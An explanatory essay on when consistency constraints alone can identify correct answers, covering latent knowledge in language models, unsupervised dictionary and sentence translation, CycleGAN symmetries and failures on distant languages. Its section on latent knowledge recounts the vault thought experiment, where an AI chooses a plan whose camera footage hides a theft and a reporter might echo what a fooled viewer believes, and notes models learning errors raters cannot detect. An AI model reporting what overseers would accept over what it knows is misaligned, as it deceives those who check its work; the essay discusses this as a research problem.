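# When consistency alone can identify the truth without labels

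## What does it mean for consistency to pin down the truth?

Most methods that learn to answer questions are trained on labels, which are correct answers supplied from outside. Labels can also be used to check a method after training. Other methods use no labels and rely on consistency constraints, which are conditions on how answers must relate to one another, stated without specifying which answers are right. For example, a statement and its negation cannot both be true, two wordings of one question should get the same answer, and a word translated from French into English and back should be unchanged. How useful these constraints are depends on whether only the true answers satisfy them or other sets of answers do too.

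### Why labels may be missing or wrong

The simplest example is an unknown language. Someone with a shelf of books in each of two languages and no bilingual dictionary has plenty of data but no labels.

Language models raise a less obvious version of the problem. A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, that learns by predicting the next piece of a text. Developers usually adjust it further on answers that people have written or rated. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes how both kinds of training can lead to false answers. A model that imitates human writing may learn to repeat common misconceptions, and a model rewarded for answers that look right may learn to make errors that its raters cannot detect. Larger models probably will not fix this, because the problem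 is what the training rewards. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) warns that the problem may get worse as people use models for harder tasks. For example, a grader who cannot follow a long proof can still grade it, and the model is then trained on that grade as if it were a true label.

A model's internals may also contain information that its output doesn't reveal. As a network processes an input, it computes vectors, which are long lists of numbers. The vector at a given point in the network for a given input is called an activation. (An embedding is a vector that represents a word or a text, placed so that similar meanings lie close together.) Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that reads some property off the activations, such as whether a sentence is about the past. *Inside-Out*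 (2025) defines hidden knowledge as the case where some function of a model's internals ranks answers more accurately than any function of its outward behaviour. Internal scoring was more accurate in all three language models tested, with an average relative gain of 40%. Measuring accuracy requires an answer key, so the result is evidence that models have hidden knowledge, but it doesn't show how to find that knowledge without a key.

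Throughout the field, researchers need questions with known answers to test whether a label-free method works. Canavan and colleagues withhold the answers during training and then use known answers to grade the method on new questions, which nobody could do for a task beyond human ability.

### Three questions about a parcel

A small example shows what constraints can and cannot determine. Somebody posts a parcel on a Saturday. Question A is whether it went by express, B is whether it arrived on Monday, and C is whether it arrived on Tuesday.

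If each "yes" and each "no" is a separate statement, there are six statements and 2⁶ = 64 ways to mark them true or false. Negation consistency, the rule that exactly one of a statement and its denial is true, reduces the 64 to 8. The table shows the count from there, with T or F for the answers to A, B and C in that order.

| Condition added | Assignments that remain | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Negation: one answer to each question | TTT, TTF, TFT, TFF, FTT, FTF, FFT, FFF | 8 |
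| A implies B: express parcels arrive on Monday | TTT, TTF, FTT, FTF, FFT, FFF | 6 |
| Exactly one of B and C: it came on one of the two days | TTF, FTF, FFT | 3 |
| Label: C is true, from a signature dated Tuesday | FFT | 1 |

Negation removes 56 of the 64 possibilities but doesn't settle any question, since each one is true in four of the remaining eight and false in the other four. The next two conditions carry some information about parcels, but they leave three assignments that satisfy every constraint. The constraints don't rank these three, so they don't show that B is probably true, even though B is true in two of them. That conclusion would need an added assumption, such as that the three are equally likely.

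One label leaves only one possible assignment, though partly by luck. If the signature had ruled out Tuesday, two assignments would have remained and the question about express post would still be open. How much a label narrows the possibilities depends on which question it answers and what the answer is.

Philosophers have argued about the gap between coherence and truth for more than a century. A coherence theory of truth holds that a proposition is true if it fits with some specified set of propositions. Bertrand Russell objected in 1907 that the theory gives no way to choose the set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* illustrates the objection with two propositions about Jane Austen, that she was hanged for murder and that she died in her bed, which each cohere with a different set. Defenders of the theory reply that truth is coherence with what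 people actually believe, and nobody believes the set in which she was hanged. This reply rules out the hanging, but only by relying on a fact about people as well as on coherence, which is a serious drawback for a method meant to go beyond human judgement.

A more modest doctrine concerns justification, or what entitles someone to hold a belief. It faces the alternative systems objection, which says that for any coherent system of beliefs there are conceivably others, just as coherent, that contradict it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, most influential coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience. In the version called weak foundationalism, coherence cannot justify beliefs from scratch but can strengthen beliefs that already have a little justification of their own. The signature on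 the parcel slip plays that role in the example above. It answers one question directly, and the constraints then determine the answers to the other two.

### Symmetry and identifiability

Before the signature is taken into account, three assignments remain, and each can be changed into another without breaking a rule. For example, changing the answer to A from T to F turns TTF into FTF, which fits equally well. A symmetry is a change like this, which alters the answers but not how well they fit the data and every constraint.

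Song (2026), in *Relational Response Fields*, gives the idea a compact mathematical form for language models. Put the model's answers to several related questions into one list, z. Let D be the linear operation that measures how far the answers depart from the relations they ought to satisfy, so that Dz = 0 means perfect consistency. Now suppose that some nonzero shift h satisfies Dh = 0. Then

D(z + h) = Dz + Dh = Dz,

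and anyone who looks only at consistency sees the same thing before and after the shift. Five paraphrases of a question about a tower's height might all return 300 metres or all return 340, and the paraphrases agree perfectly either way. In a synthetic test Song added a shift of this sort and measured an inconsistency of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is zero up to rounding, alongside an error of 0.877 against the truth. Literal repetition did not help: copying every relation sixteen times, with the weights adjusted to match, left the difficulty of recovery where it was. An outside check such as a label or a program test, which Song calls an anchor, can help, because it responds to shifts that the relations among the answers cannot register. For the paraphrases, one trusted height would do.

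Identifiability means that the data and constraints leave only one possible solution, or only solutions that differ harmlessly. For example, rotating a whole map of word embeddings changes the coordinates but not the distances, so it is harmless to anyone who uses only the distances. *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* (2026), which covers combining several raters' outlines of medical images, describes a harmful case as a standard failure: swapping "true" and "false" throughout. If raters may be worse than chance, the same marks could come from good raters and a correct labelling or from bad raters and an inverted one. The paper's remedy is to assume that every rater beats guessing and to use at least three raters who judge independently. Both conditions are claims about the raters that cannot be verified from the marks alone.

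With a single rater the ambiguity is worse. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) proves that a continuum of explanations then fits the same data, even if the rater is known to be better than chance. For example, if a rater answers "yes" to 60% of items, with no pattern that distinguishes one item from another, the rater may be flawless and 60% of the items truly "yes". But it may also be that half the items are truly "yes", and the rater says "yes" to 90% of those and 30% of the rest, which also averages 60%. Ratings of more items by the same rater would make the 60% estimate more precise but would not help us choose between these explanations.

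### What breaks a tie

A method run on an ambiguous problem still returns an answer. Its inductive bias is whatever makes it return one solution rather than another that fits equally well. This bias may be deliberate, such as a preference for simple rules, or a side effect of how the computer searches for a solution.

Gao and Jiang (2026), in *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*, study the accidental kind. In abductive learning, a network guesses labels for raw inputs, and logical rules connect those guesses to observed outcomes. The guesses are revised to fit the outcomes and then become the targets for the next round of training. Several complete sets of labels may explain the same outcomes. One of their constructions has four yes/no labels in two pairs, and three sets fit: the correct one, the one with the first pair reversed, and the one with the second pair reversed. Gao and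 Jiang kept the rules, the objective and the starting point fixed and changed only how correcting one prediction affects the others. Training reached a different set of labels each time. In ordinary training on images, SGD and Adam, two standard procedures for adjusting a network, also led to different explanations of the same supervision.

Suppose that any two label sets that obey the rules differ in at least two labels. Once the network gives more than half its probability to such sets, later changes to those spillovers, within certain limits on step size, cannot move it off the set it has settled on, whether that set is right or wrong. Gao and Jiang also prove that even when only the true labels satisfy every constraint, training can stop in a state that breaks some constraints and mislabels the inputs. So even when a problem has only one solution, whether a particular procedure reaches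 it has to be shown separately.

### Truth, latent knowledge and human judgement

For a language model, "the right answer" can mean at least three things. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) has a story that helps distinguish them. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan and picks a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. Suppose a plan lets a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera.

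The diamond is in fact gone, but a human judge who sees only the footage would mark "the diamond is safe" as correct. The prediction model had to account for the tampering to forecast the footage, so it represents the tampering internally. This is an example of latent knowledge, which is information a model represents whether or not its outputs report it.

Latent knowledge can be wrong. If a model has misjudged the thief's route, a method that reads the model perfectly will return the same wrong answer. Latent knowledge is also hard to define. Christiano and colleagues do not formally define what a model knows, but they give informal signs of it. One is that a feature of the model's computation reliably tracks a fact and improves the model's predictions by doing so. Burns and colleagues add that a probe can find whether a statement is true only if the model can evaluate its truth and actually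 does so while processing the statement.

Consistency doesn't guarantee truth, because a mistaken judge can be perfectly coherent. Suppose developers train a reporter, an added component that answers questions about the vault, on scenes simple enough for people to check. The reporter might translate what the prediction model has worked out, or it might work out what a person watching the footage would conclude. Both kinds of reporter give identical answers on the training scenes and earn identical scores. Both also respect negation, since a person fooled by the camera believes that the diamond is safe and denies that it is missing. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) relays the broader objection that many prominent features inside a model satisfy logical consistency, and knowledge is only one of them.

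Stricter checks might separate the two reporters. One check could compare two nearly identical scenes, one with clumsy tampering and one with tampering that no viewer could notice. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the clumsy scene fails the check. But a reporter could learn to pass whatever comparisons people can make. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some such strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency checks would determine the truth on their own. They think the choice between consistent stories depends heavily on inductive bias, though they call their argument far from watertight. Some check might still make honest answers by far the easiest way to stay consistent.

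### What to ask of a method

Three questions apply to any method that relies on consistency: what does the constraint exclude, which symmetries remain, and what determines the choice among the remaining solutions? In the parcel example, the two constraints beyond negation exclude five of the eight assignments, the answer to A can still change freely whenever B is true, and a signature determines which remaining assignment is chosen. With real methods, the third question is often the hardest to answer, because the choice may depend on a starting point or a search procedure that nobody thought of as an assumption.

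Most of the constraints are of four kinds. Structural match requires the relations within one collection, such as the distances between words in one language, to reappear in another. Translation without a dictionary relies on this. Agreement requires separate attempts at a question to reach the same answer, as when self-consistency decoding takes the most common of a model's sampled answers. Negation requires exactly one of "yes" and "no" to be judged true for a given question, and contrast-consistent search looks for a direction in a model's activations that meets this requirement. Mutual predictability requires a language model to be able to guess each label from the others. Internal coherence maximization combines this requirement with simple logical rules.

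## How can two languages be matched without a dictionary?

A program can sometimes build a bilingual dictionary from unrelated texts in two languages by matching the languages' structure. It first builds word embeddings for each language separately, giving similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, so "cat" is near "dog" and far from "parliament". Each language then forms a cloud of points in a few hundred dimensions, where the distances between points reflect how people use the words. If the French and English clouds have nearly the same shape, rotating one onto the other pairs up the words.

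### The isomorphism assumption

An isomorphism is a one-to-one matching between two structures that preserves the relations inside each. The isomorphism assumption is that the clouds of two languages match in this way, at least roughly. In *Towards cross-lingual distributed representations without parallel text trained with adversarial autoencoders*, Miceli Barone (2016) hypothesized that if people use two languages to convey similar things in similar contexts, the processes that produce the words should be approximately isomorphic, and a program should in principle be able to learn the matching from separate texts.

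Miceli Barone's main argument is that bilingual children learn to translate even though they encounter very few sentences alongside a translation. This suggests that their brains use either one set of concepts for both languages or two sets with nearly the same structure. The comparison with a program that reads only text is imperfect, because a child may hear "dog" and "chien" while looking at the same dog, and the program has no such cues. Miceli Barone acknowledges these cues but calls them distant and noisy.

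### Triangles and squares

Two languages might each have just three words, whose embeddings form a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5. Of the six ways to pair the words across the languages, only one preserves every distance, because each word in a language has a different pair of distances to the other two (3 and 4, 3 and 5, or 4 and 5). If all three distances were equal, all six pairings would fit perfectly, and the distances could not identify the right one.

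| Shape formed by the words | Possible pairings | Pairings that keep every distance |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle with sides 3, 4, 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Triangle with sides 3, 4, 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Equilateral triangle | 6 | 6 |
| Square | 24 | 8 |

Asymmetry makes the match identifiable. Measuring the equilateral triangle more precisely doesn't help, but a label, meaning a known pair, can. One known pair reduces the square's eight pairings to two, the correct one and a reflection across the diagonal through the known corner. A second known pair at a neighbouring corner would settle the match, but one at the opposite corner adds nothing, because the reflection leaves that corner in place too.

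Real languages are never exact copies, so the asymmetry also has to be larger than the mismatch between them. If one distance is 0.2 longer in the second language and the other two are 0.1 shorter, a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 becomes one with sides 3.2, 3.9 and 4.9. The correct pairing has a total squared error of 0.06, and the best wrong one has 1.46. The same changes turn a nearly equilateral triangle with sides 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 into one with sides 5.2, 5.0 and 5.1. The correct pairing still has an error of 0.06, but a wrong pairing has an error of zero.

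### From two clouds to a dictionary

Conneau, Lample and colleagues developed the classic procedure in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017). They took 300-dimensional embeddings trained separately on each language's Wikipedia and kept the 200,000 most frequent words. There were too many possible pairings to try them all, so they looked for a single matrix W that maps all the source embeddings onto the target embeddings. They kept W close to orthogonal so that it could rotate or reflect the embeddings but not stretch them, which preserves the distances between source words.

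The procedure first finds a rough rotation, W, by adversarial training. A network called a discriminator learns to distinguish rotated source-word vectors from target-word vectors, while training also adjusts W to make the discriminator fail. Once the discriminator does no better than chance, the two clouds of vectors have the same density everywhere, as far as the discriminator can detect. Conneau and colleagues gave it only the 50,000 most frequent words, because embeddings of rare words are less reliable.

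The rough rotation then yields a provisional dictionary. Among frequent words, the procedure keeps a pair only if each word is the other's nearest neighbour. Plain distance works badly here, because in high-dimensional spaces some points, known as hubs, are close to a great many others. Conneau and colleagues therefore score a source word x and a target word y by

CSLS(Wx, y) = 2 cos(Wx, y) − r(Wx) − r(y).

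Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, and r is a word's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the other language. A hub has a high average, so its score drops.

Finding the best rotation for a given dictionary is an old problem with an exact solution, the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Put the source vectors of the paired words in the columns of a matrix X and the target vectors, in the same order, in the columns of Y. The aim is to find the orthogonal W that minimises ‖WX − Y‖², the sum of the squared differences. Because W preserves lengths,

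‖WX − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(WXYᵀ),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and only the last term depends on W. The singular value decomposition writes YXᵀ as UΣVᵀ, with U and V orthogonal and Σ diagonal with no negative entries. The trace then equals tr(UᵀWVΣ). The matrix UᵀWV is itself orthogonal, and no entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, so the trace is largest when UᵀWV is the identity. That gives

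W = UVᵀ.

This solution is unique as long as no diagonal entry of Σ is zero, but its accuracy depends on the dictionary's. For an equilateral triangle, the formula gives a perfect fit for each of the six pairings, including the five wrong ones.

The better rotation gives a better dictionary, which gives a better rotation, and so on. The first round produced most of the improvement, and further rounds usually added less than one percentage point to accuracy. For English to Spanish, the rough rotation with plain nearest neighbours put a correct translation first for 69.8% of test words. The correction for hubs raised this to 75.7%, and the Procrustes step raised it to 81.7%. A rotation fitted to a real dictionary of 5,000 words scored 81.4%. Accuracy was much lower for distant pairs such as English and Chinese.

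Conneau and colleagues also needed a way to decide when to stop training without consulting a dictionary. They used the average similarity between 10,000 frequent words and their proposed translations. This average tracked the true accuracy well, though they needed a dictionary to confirm it.

English–Italian accuracy rose from 45.1% with embeddings from general web pages to 66.2% with embeddings from Wikipedia. Conneau and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the change of texts and suspect that words co-occur in similar ways in the Wikipedias of different languages. So the isomorphism depends partly on the texts, as well as on the two languages.

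### From words to sentences

Word-by-word translation gets word order, grammar and idiom wrong. Two systems learned to translate whole sentences, still without any translated text. *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only* (2017) starts from crude word-by-word translations made with a dictionary from Conneau and colleagues' method. *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (2017) gives both languages a shared encoder, the part of the network that turns a sentence into vectors, and supplies it with already aligned word embeddings.

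Both systems improve through back-translation. The current French-to-English model turns a genuine French sentence x into rough English, M(x). The English-to-French model then trains on that pair, with M(x) as the input and x as the correct output. Training minimises −log P(x | M(x)), where P is the probability that the English-to-French model gives to x, and does the same for English sentences in the opposite direction. Because the correct output is always a sentence a person wrote, the model learns to produce real French even from clumsy input. It can then make better examples for training the French-to-English model.

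The other exercise is denoising. A program deletes or reorders some words in a sentence, and the network learns to restore the original. *Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (2020) defines separate objectives for denoising and back-translation.

*Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* reported BLEU scores of 15.56 for French to English and 10.21 for German to English. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. According to *Robust Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation with Adversarial Denoising Training* (2020), the best systems by then also pre-trained one language model on several languages.

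### Why the round trip is too weak

Back-translation trains a model to recover the original sentence from its translation into the other language. This requirement alone hardly restricts the translation. A French-to-English model could translate "chien" as "cat" and "chat" as "dog", and every French sentence would still be recovered as long as the English-to-French model reversed the swap.

Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017), in *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings*, give the general argument. Let h translate French into English and let h′ translate back, so that h′ ∘ h, meaning h followed by h′, returns every French sentence unchanged. Now let Π be any invertible relabelling of English. Apply Π after translating into English and undo it before translating back:

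(h′ ∘ Π⁻¹) ∘ (Π ∘ h) = h′ ∘ h.

The relabelling cancels, so a round trip cannot distinguish the correct translation from any invertible scrambling of it.

The round trip does rule out translators that lose information. Miceli Barone first tried adversarial training alone, and the network soon mapped almost every word to the same vector, which the discriminator happened to accept. Adding a second network to reconstruct the original word prevented this, but the dictionary was still poor. The first network mapped English "computer" to Italian "computer" and placed "rain" among words for frost and storms, but the nearest word to "France" was "Radiomobile".

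### Relabellings that leave the distribution unchanged

Swapping cats and dogs fails a different test, which is whether the translations resemble ordinary English. English texts mention barking dogs far more often than barking cats. Distribution matching makes this test precise by requiring the translations, taken together, to have the same statistics as genuine English text. This rules out every relabelling except those that preserve the statistics, which are called measure-preserving automorphisms.

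Researchers have worked out the consequences mostly for images, particularly for CycleGAN, a system that can learn to turn photographs of horses into photographs of zebras from two unpaired collections. CycleGAN combines the round-trip condition with distribution matching in both directions. In *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020) prove that, if a perfect solution exists, there are exactly as many perfect solutions as automorphisms of the source collection. Applying an automorphism before translating, and undoing it after translating back, turns one perfect solution into another. Conversely, any two perfect solutions differ by exactly one automorphism. The same reasoning explains the counts for the triangles and the square, since a shape fits its copy in as many ways as it fits itself.

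Networks do learn these unwanted solutions. Moriakov and colleagues trained CycleGAN to translate MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into itself. The natural solution leaves every image unchanged, but the network tended to permute the digits, for example turning 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s. They also trained networks to convert one type of brain scan into another and then flipped the results left to right. The loss, which measures how badly an output violates the training conditions, rose only from 0.83 to 1.01. But the flipped scans were far from the true ones. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of closeness, fell from 23.8 to 15.4 decibels. Moriakov and colleagues advise against using CycleGAN to translate between very different kinds of images in critical tasks such as medical imaging.

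Asymmetry solved the problem for the 3, 4, 5 triangle, but it is not generally enough for continuous data. Shrestha and Fu (2024) prove in *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation* that, under mild conditions, every continuous distribution has an automorphism that changes something. For example, if we list the buildings in a town with many houses and a few towers by height, we can exchange the shortest with the tallest, the second shortest with the second tallest, and so on. The list still contains the same heights, however lopsided it was, but the gaps between buildings have changed. Two houses that differed by ten centimetres may have become two towers that differ by forty metres.

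A map that preserves distances cannot do this to a lopsided list. Word alignment therefore depends on asymmetry and on an inductive bias, the decision to consider only rotations and reflections. Even with both, the method needs detailed statistics. Conneau and colleagues tried and failed to align the two clouds by matching only their averages and overall spread, which leaves each main axis free to point either way.

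### Simplicity, groups and a single pair

CycleGAN has no rule against stretching, yet it often gives sensible results. Galanti and colleagues propose that the desired map is usually the simplest one that matches the distributions, and that researchers unknowingly pick networks too small to represent the others. They illustrate this with two parallel line segments that have points spread evenly along them. Infinitely many maps carry one segment evenly onto the other, for instance by cutting it into pieces and shuffling them. A network with one hidden layer of two units can represent only two of these maps, one that keeps the points in order and one that reverses them. Simplicity can't determine which of the two is correct, because the segment is symmetric.

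Galanti and colleagues tested the idea by varying the number of layers in a network that turns photographs of men into photographs of women. They measured how far the distribution of outputs was from that of real photographs of women and how much each face still resembled the original.

| Layers | Distance from real photographs (lower is better) | Similarity to the original face (higher is better) |
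|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.527 | 0.301 |
| 6 | 0.203 | 0.269 |
| 8 | 0.091 | 0.103 |

Adding layers to the network made the photographs more realistic but less related to the person in the original. Galanti and colleagues address this by training a small network to establish the correspondence, then training a larger one to stay close to the small one while improving the images.

Their theory predicts that simple automorphisms are rare. To test this, they trained networks of 2 to 12 layers to map a collection to itself, rewarding any departure from the obvious solution, and found no automorphism. This result is hard to reconcile with the permuted digits, unless digits are a special case. Digits fall into ten classes, and Moriakov and colleagues suggest that a network that separates a digit's class from its handwriting style can permute the classes freely. The theorem that limits the number of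 simple maps also assumes that a deep network's function essentially determines its internal weights, which has not been proved in general.

Shrestha and Fu use extra information instead of simplicity. A bell curve centred on 0 looks the same after a flip around 0, and one centred on 10 looks the same after a flip around 10, but neither flip preserves both curves. They therefore divide each collection into groups by some shared trait, such as hair colour, and require every group to match its counterpart. Two groups are diverse enough if, for any two separate regions of the data, at least one of the groups puts different proportions of its members in the two regions. If each pair of groups fails this test with probability at most ρ, then with I groups the method identifies the correct map with probability at least

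1 − ρ^(I(I−1)/2).

For ρ = 0.5, two groups guarantee only 50%, while four groups guarantee 98.4% because they form six pairs. The formula assumes the pairs fail independently, which is a strong assumption because the pairs share groups.

In a test that translated digits into digits rotated by 90 degrees, the method had an average perceptual error of 0.11, compared with 0.27 for standard CycleGAN. But the test grouped the images by digit, which is what the translation was supposed to preserve. Shrestha and Fu call the method unsupervised because it uses no matched pairs of images, although the group names are labels in the sense used here. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) extends the approach to flow matching, a newer way of transforming one distribution into another.

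Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, replace the groups with one correct pair and an assumption about structure. For each input feature, there must be a set of output features for which that input is the only influence they all share. Among the maps that match the distributions, the method picks the one with the fewest input-to-output influences. Any remaining error can only swap features or transform them individually, and only finitely many such errors preserve the distribution. One randomly chosen pair rules out all of them with probability one.

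A single known pair helps less with the equilateral triangle. It would leave two of the six pairings possible, because one reflection keeps the known corner in place. In a continuous space, a wrong map would almost always move a randomly chosen point. Real data fit the assumptions only roughly, and Shrestha and colleagues find that up to ten pairs are usually enough for images of 128 by 128 pixels.

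### A theory for animal communication

Distribution matching requires two collections about roughly the same things, and whale communication is unlikely to cover the same topics as English text. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) drops that requirement. It defines the goal as agreement with a hypothetical perfect translator. Instead of a matching collection of English text, it uses a prior, which assigns each English text a probability of being a plausible translation. A language model with a suitable prompt might supply this prior. The method considers a fixed family of one-to-one translators, which must include the correct one, and picks the translator whose outputs are most probable under the prior.

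Their first model represents each language's knowledge as a network of facts. Suppose the English facts are that sharks eat sharks, sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, and herring eat small crustaceans. The Welsh text consists of "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd siarc eog" and "bwytaodd eog bennog". "Bwytaodd" appears in every sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only sharks eat their own kind, so "siarc" is "shark", which makes "eog" salmon and "bennog" herring.

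In the general version, the English network has n items with an average of d links each, and the source language covers r of those items. A number α between 0 and 1 measures how far the two networks agree, and the translator sees m source sentences. Goldwasser and colleagues generate the links at random and prove that, with at least 99% probability, the share of mistranslated sentences is at most a constant times

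log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m).

Quadrupling the number of sentences halves the second term. Adding text does not reduce the first term, which reflects ambiguities in the networks themselves, such as several triangles of facts with the same pattern. Doubling the number of links per item halves the first term, while halving the agreement quadruples it. More complex languages can therefore be matched with less agreement, because each item has more links to distinguish it.

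Complexity helps because random networks are rarely symmetric. If every animal ate every other animal, the network would have every possible link, yet every pairing would fit. The theorem excludes nearly complete networks, but a real language might have regularities that a random network lacks.

Their second model assumes no linguistic structure at all. Instead, a random fraction α of all texts is nonsense in both languages, like "I died 3 times tomorrow", and a wrong translator will sooner or later produce some of it. The error is then at most a constant times

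log |Θ| / (α min(m, |T|)),

where |Θ| is the number of candidate translators and |T| is roughly the number of texts in the source language. Since log |Θ| is the length of a description of the translator, the translator must be much simpler than the language. Goldwasser and colleagues think this is realistic, because a translator doesn't need to know that calves nurse from their mothers, whereas a program that writes plausible English does. They also prove that for some families of translators no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

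The theorems show that the text contains enough information to find a good translator, but they don't give a practical way to find it. Even a test with nine source items and ten English ones has 3,628,800 possible translators. All the experiments used synthetic languages, and Goldwasser and colleagues say that their models are not meant to describe natural ones accurately. Whether whale communication is complex enough, or shares enough with anything English can express, is still an empirical question. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) cites this theory and studies codes that artificial agents develop among themselves.

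Success would also be hard to recognise. Goldwasser and colleagues would consider it a good sign if millions of translations were fluent and stayed consistent over time. But they also describe two beings who converse through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

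## When are two languages or two models too different to match?

Conneau and colleagues' procedure finds a correct Spanish translation for about 82% of English test words without a dictionary. *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić, 2018) tested the same procedure on languages that the original experiments left out. The procedure translated fewer than one in a thousand English words correctly into Finnish. Researchers have since disagreed about how much of this failure comes from the languages and how much from a poor search or a shortage of text.

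### Where word matching fails

Søgaard and colleagues trained embeddings on each language's Wikipedia and tested them on 1,500 word pairs per language. The table gives the percentage of words whose top-ranked translation was correct. In the version with weak labels, they skipped adversarial training and started the Procrustes step from words spelled the same in both languages. Graph distance measures how differently words connect to their neighbours in the two languages.

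| Language pair | No labels (%) | Identically spelled words as labels (%) | Graph distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.89 | 82.62 | 2.07 |
| English–Polish | 46.83 | 52.63 | 2.56 |
| English–Turkish | 32.71 | 39.22 | 3.14 |
| English–Hungarian | 45.06 | 46.56 | 3.27 |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.62 | 24.35 | 3.98 |
| English–Greek | 0.07 | 42.96 | 5.01 |
| English–Estonian | 0.00 | 31.45 | 6.61 |
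| English–Finnish | 0.09 | 28.01 | 7.33 |

Identically spelled words are weak labels because some of them are wrong. For example, the German word "Gift" means poison. Using these words as labels hardly changed the result for English–Spanish, but it worked for all three pairs on which the label-free method had failed. Even for Greek, which has its own alphabet, the result rose to 42.96%, presumably because Greek Wikipedia contains many names in Latin letters.

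Søgaard and colleagues suspected that the method has trouble with rich morphology, where one word takes many forms. Finnish and Estonian nouns have more than ten cases each, but so do Hungarian nouns, and the method worked fairly well on Hungarian. It failed on Greek, which has only three cases. A better predictor was where a language marks grammatical relations. Hungarian, Polish and Turkish mark them mainly on the dependent word, as English does in "the dog's tail". Finnish, Estonian and Greek mark at least some of them on the word that governs it. But this pattern comes from very few languages, and it applies only to matching them with English, since Estonian and Finnish could be matched with each other.

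The source of the text mattered as much as the language. Søgaard and colleagues took 1.1 million sentences per language from each of Wikipedia, European Parliament proceedings and medical documents. English and Spanish matched well when both texts came from the same source, but accuracy was close to zero when they came from different ones.

The algorithm that produced the embeddings also mattered. Skip-gram learns embeddings by predicting the surrounding words from a word, and CBOW by predicting a word from its surroundings. English–Spanish accuracy was 81.89% with skip-gram embeddings for both languages, but 0.00% when the Spanish embeddings came from CBOW instead. The CBOW embeddings were about as good as the skip-gram ones at predicting which Spanish words people consider similar, so poor quality doesn't explain the failure.

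### Comparing neighbour graphs

Søgaard and colleagues tested the isomorphism assumption by turning each set of embeddings into a graph that linked words to their nearest neighbours. They drew ten random samples of frequent English nouns and compared each sample's graph with the graph of its Spanish translations. Only one of the ten pairs was isomorphic. Since even an easy language pair usually fails this test, the researchers needed a measure of how far two graphs are from matching.

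Let A be the adjacency matrix of a graph, with a 1 wherever two words are linked and a 0 elsewhere. Let D be the diagonal matrix that gives each word's number of links. The Laplacian of the graph is L = D − A. Its eigenvalues summarise the pattern of links and do not depend on the order in which the words are listed. For each graph, find the smallest number of its largest eigenvalues that make up more than 90% of their total, and let k be the smaller of these two numbers. The distance between the graphs is

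Δ = (λ₁ − μ₁)² + … + (λₖ − μₖ)²,

where λ and μ are the eigenvalues of the two graphs, in descending order. For example, three words linked in a chain have eigenvalues 3, 1 and 0, and three words linked in a triangle have 3, 3 and 0. In both cases, the two largest are needed to pass 90%, so Δ = (3 − 3)² + (1 − 3)² = 4.

Across the eight language pairs, accuracy fell as Δ rose (correlation −0.89). However, Søgaard and colleagues calculated Δ from small samples of words and their known translations, so this version needs a dictionary. A low Δ also doesn't guarantee that the correct match can be identified. Two different graphs can have the same eigenvalues, and even identical graphs can have several equally good matches, as the equilateral triangle does.

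### When the search starts in the wrong place

*A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2020) looks for the step at which matching fails in VecMap, a method that doesn't use adversarial training. VecMap lists each word's similarities to the other words in its own language, sorted by size. Words from the two languages with similar lists become provisional translations of each other. VecMap then alternates between refining the mapping and refining the dictionary, as Conneau and colleagues' procedure does, in a stage Li and colleagues call self-learning. An earlier comparison had found that VecMap scored 0% on 87 of 210 distant language pairs.

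When Li and colleagues started self-learning from a dictionary written by people, it worked on all the distant language pairs they tested, and 74 to 154 word pairs were enough to reach the highest accuracy. They then varied the quality of the starting dictionary and found that self-learning succeeds only when the quality is above a threshold. VecMap's starting dictionaries met this threshold for similar languages but not for distant ones.

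Li and colleagues' remedy, iterative dimension reduction, requires no labels. It first compresses the embeddings to the 50 dimensions along which they vary most, which removes detail that may be peculiar to one language. After matching the compressed embeddings, it translates the 4,000 most frequent words and uses the result as the starting dictionary for 100 dimensions, then 200 and finally 300. Li and colleagues also remove the direction of greatest variation, which made almost all Japanese words look alike. This direction accounted for 96.71% of the variance in Japanese, compared with 5.6% in Spanish.

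| Direction | VecMap (%) | With both changes, no labels (%) | VecMap started from a human dictionary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 0.07 | 37.33 | 37.07 |
| Chinese to English | 0.00 | 35.27 | 35.20 |
| English to Japanese | 1.03 | 48.87 | 49.01 |
| Japanese to English | 32.67 | 33.08 | 33.36 |
| English to Vietnamese | 0.73 | 47.60 | 47.13 |
| Vietnamese to English | 0.73 | 55.53 | 57.80 |
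| English to Thai | 0.00 | 21.60 | 24.20 |
| Thai to English | 0.07 | 13.64 | 17.76 |

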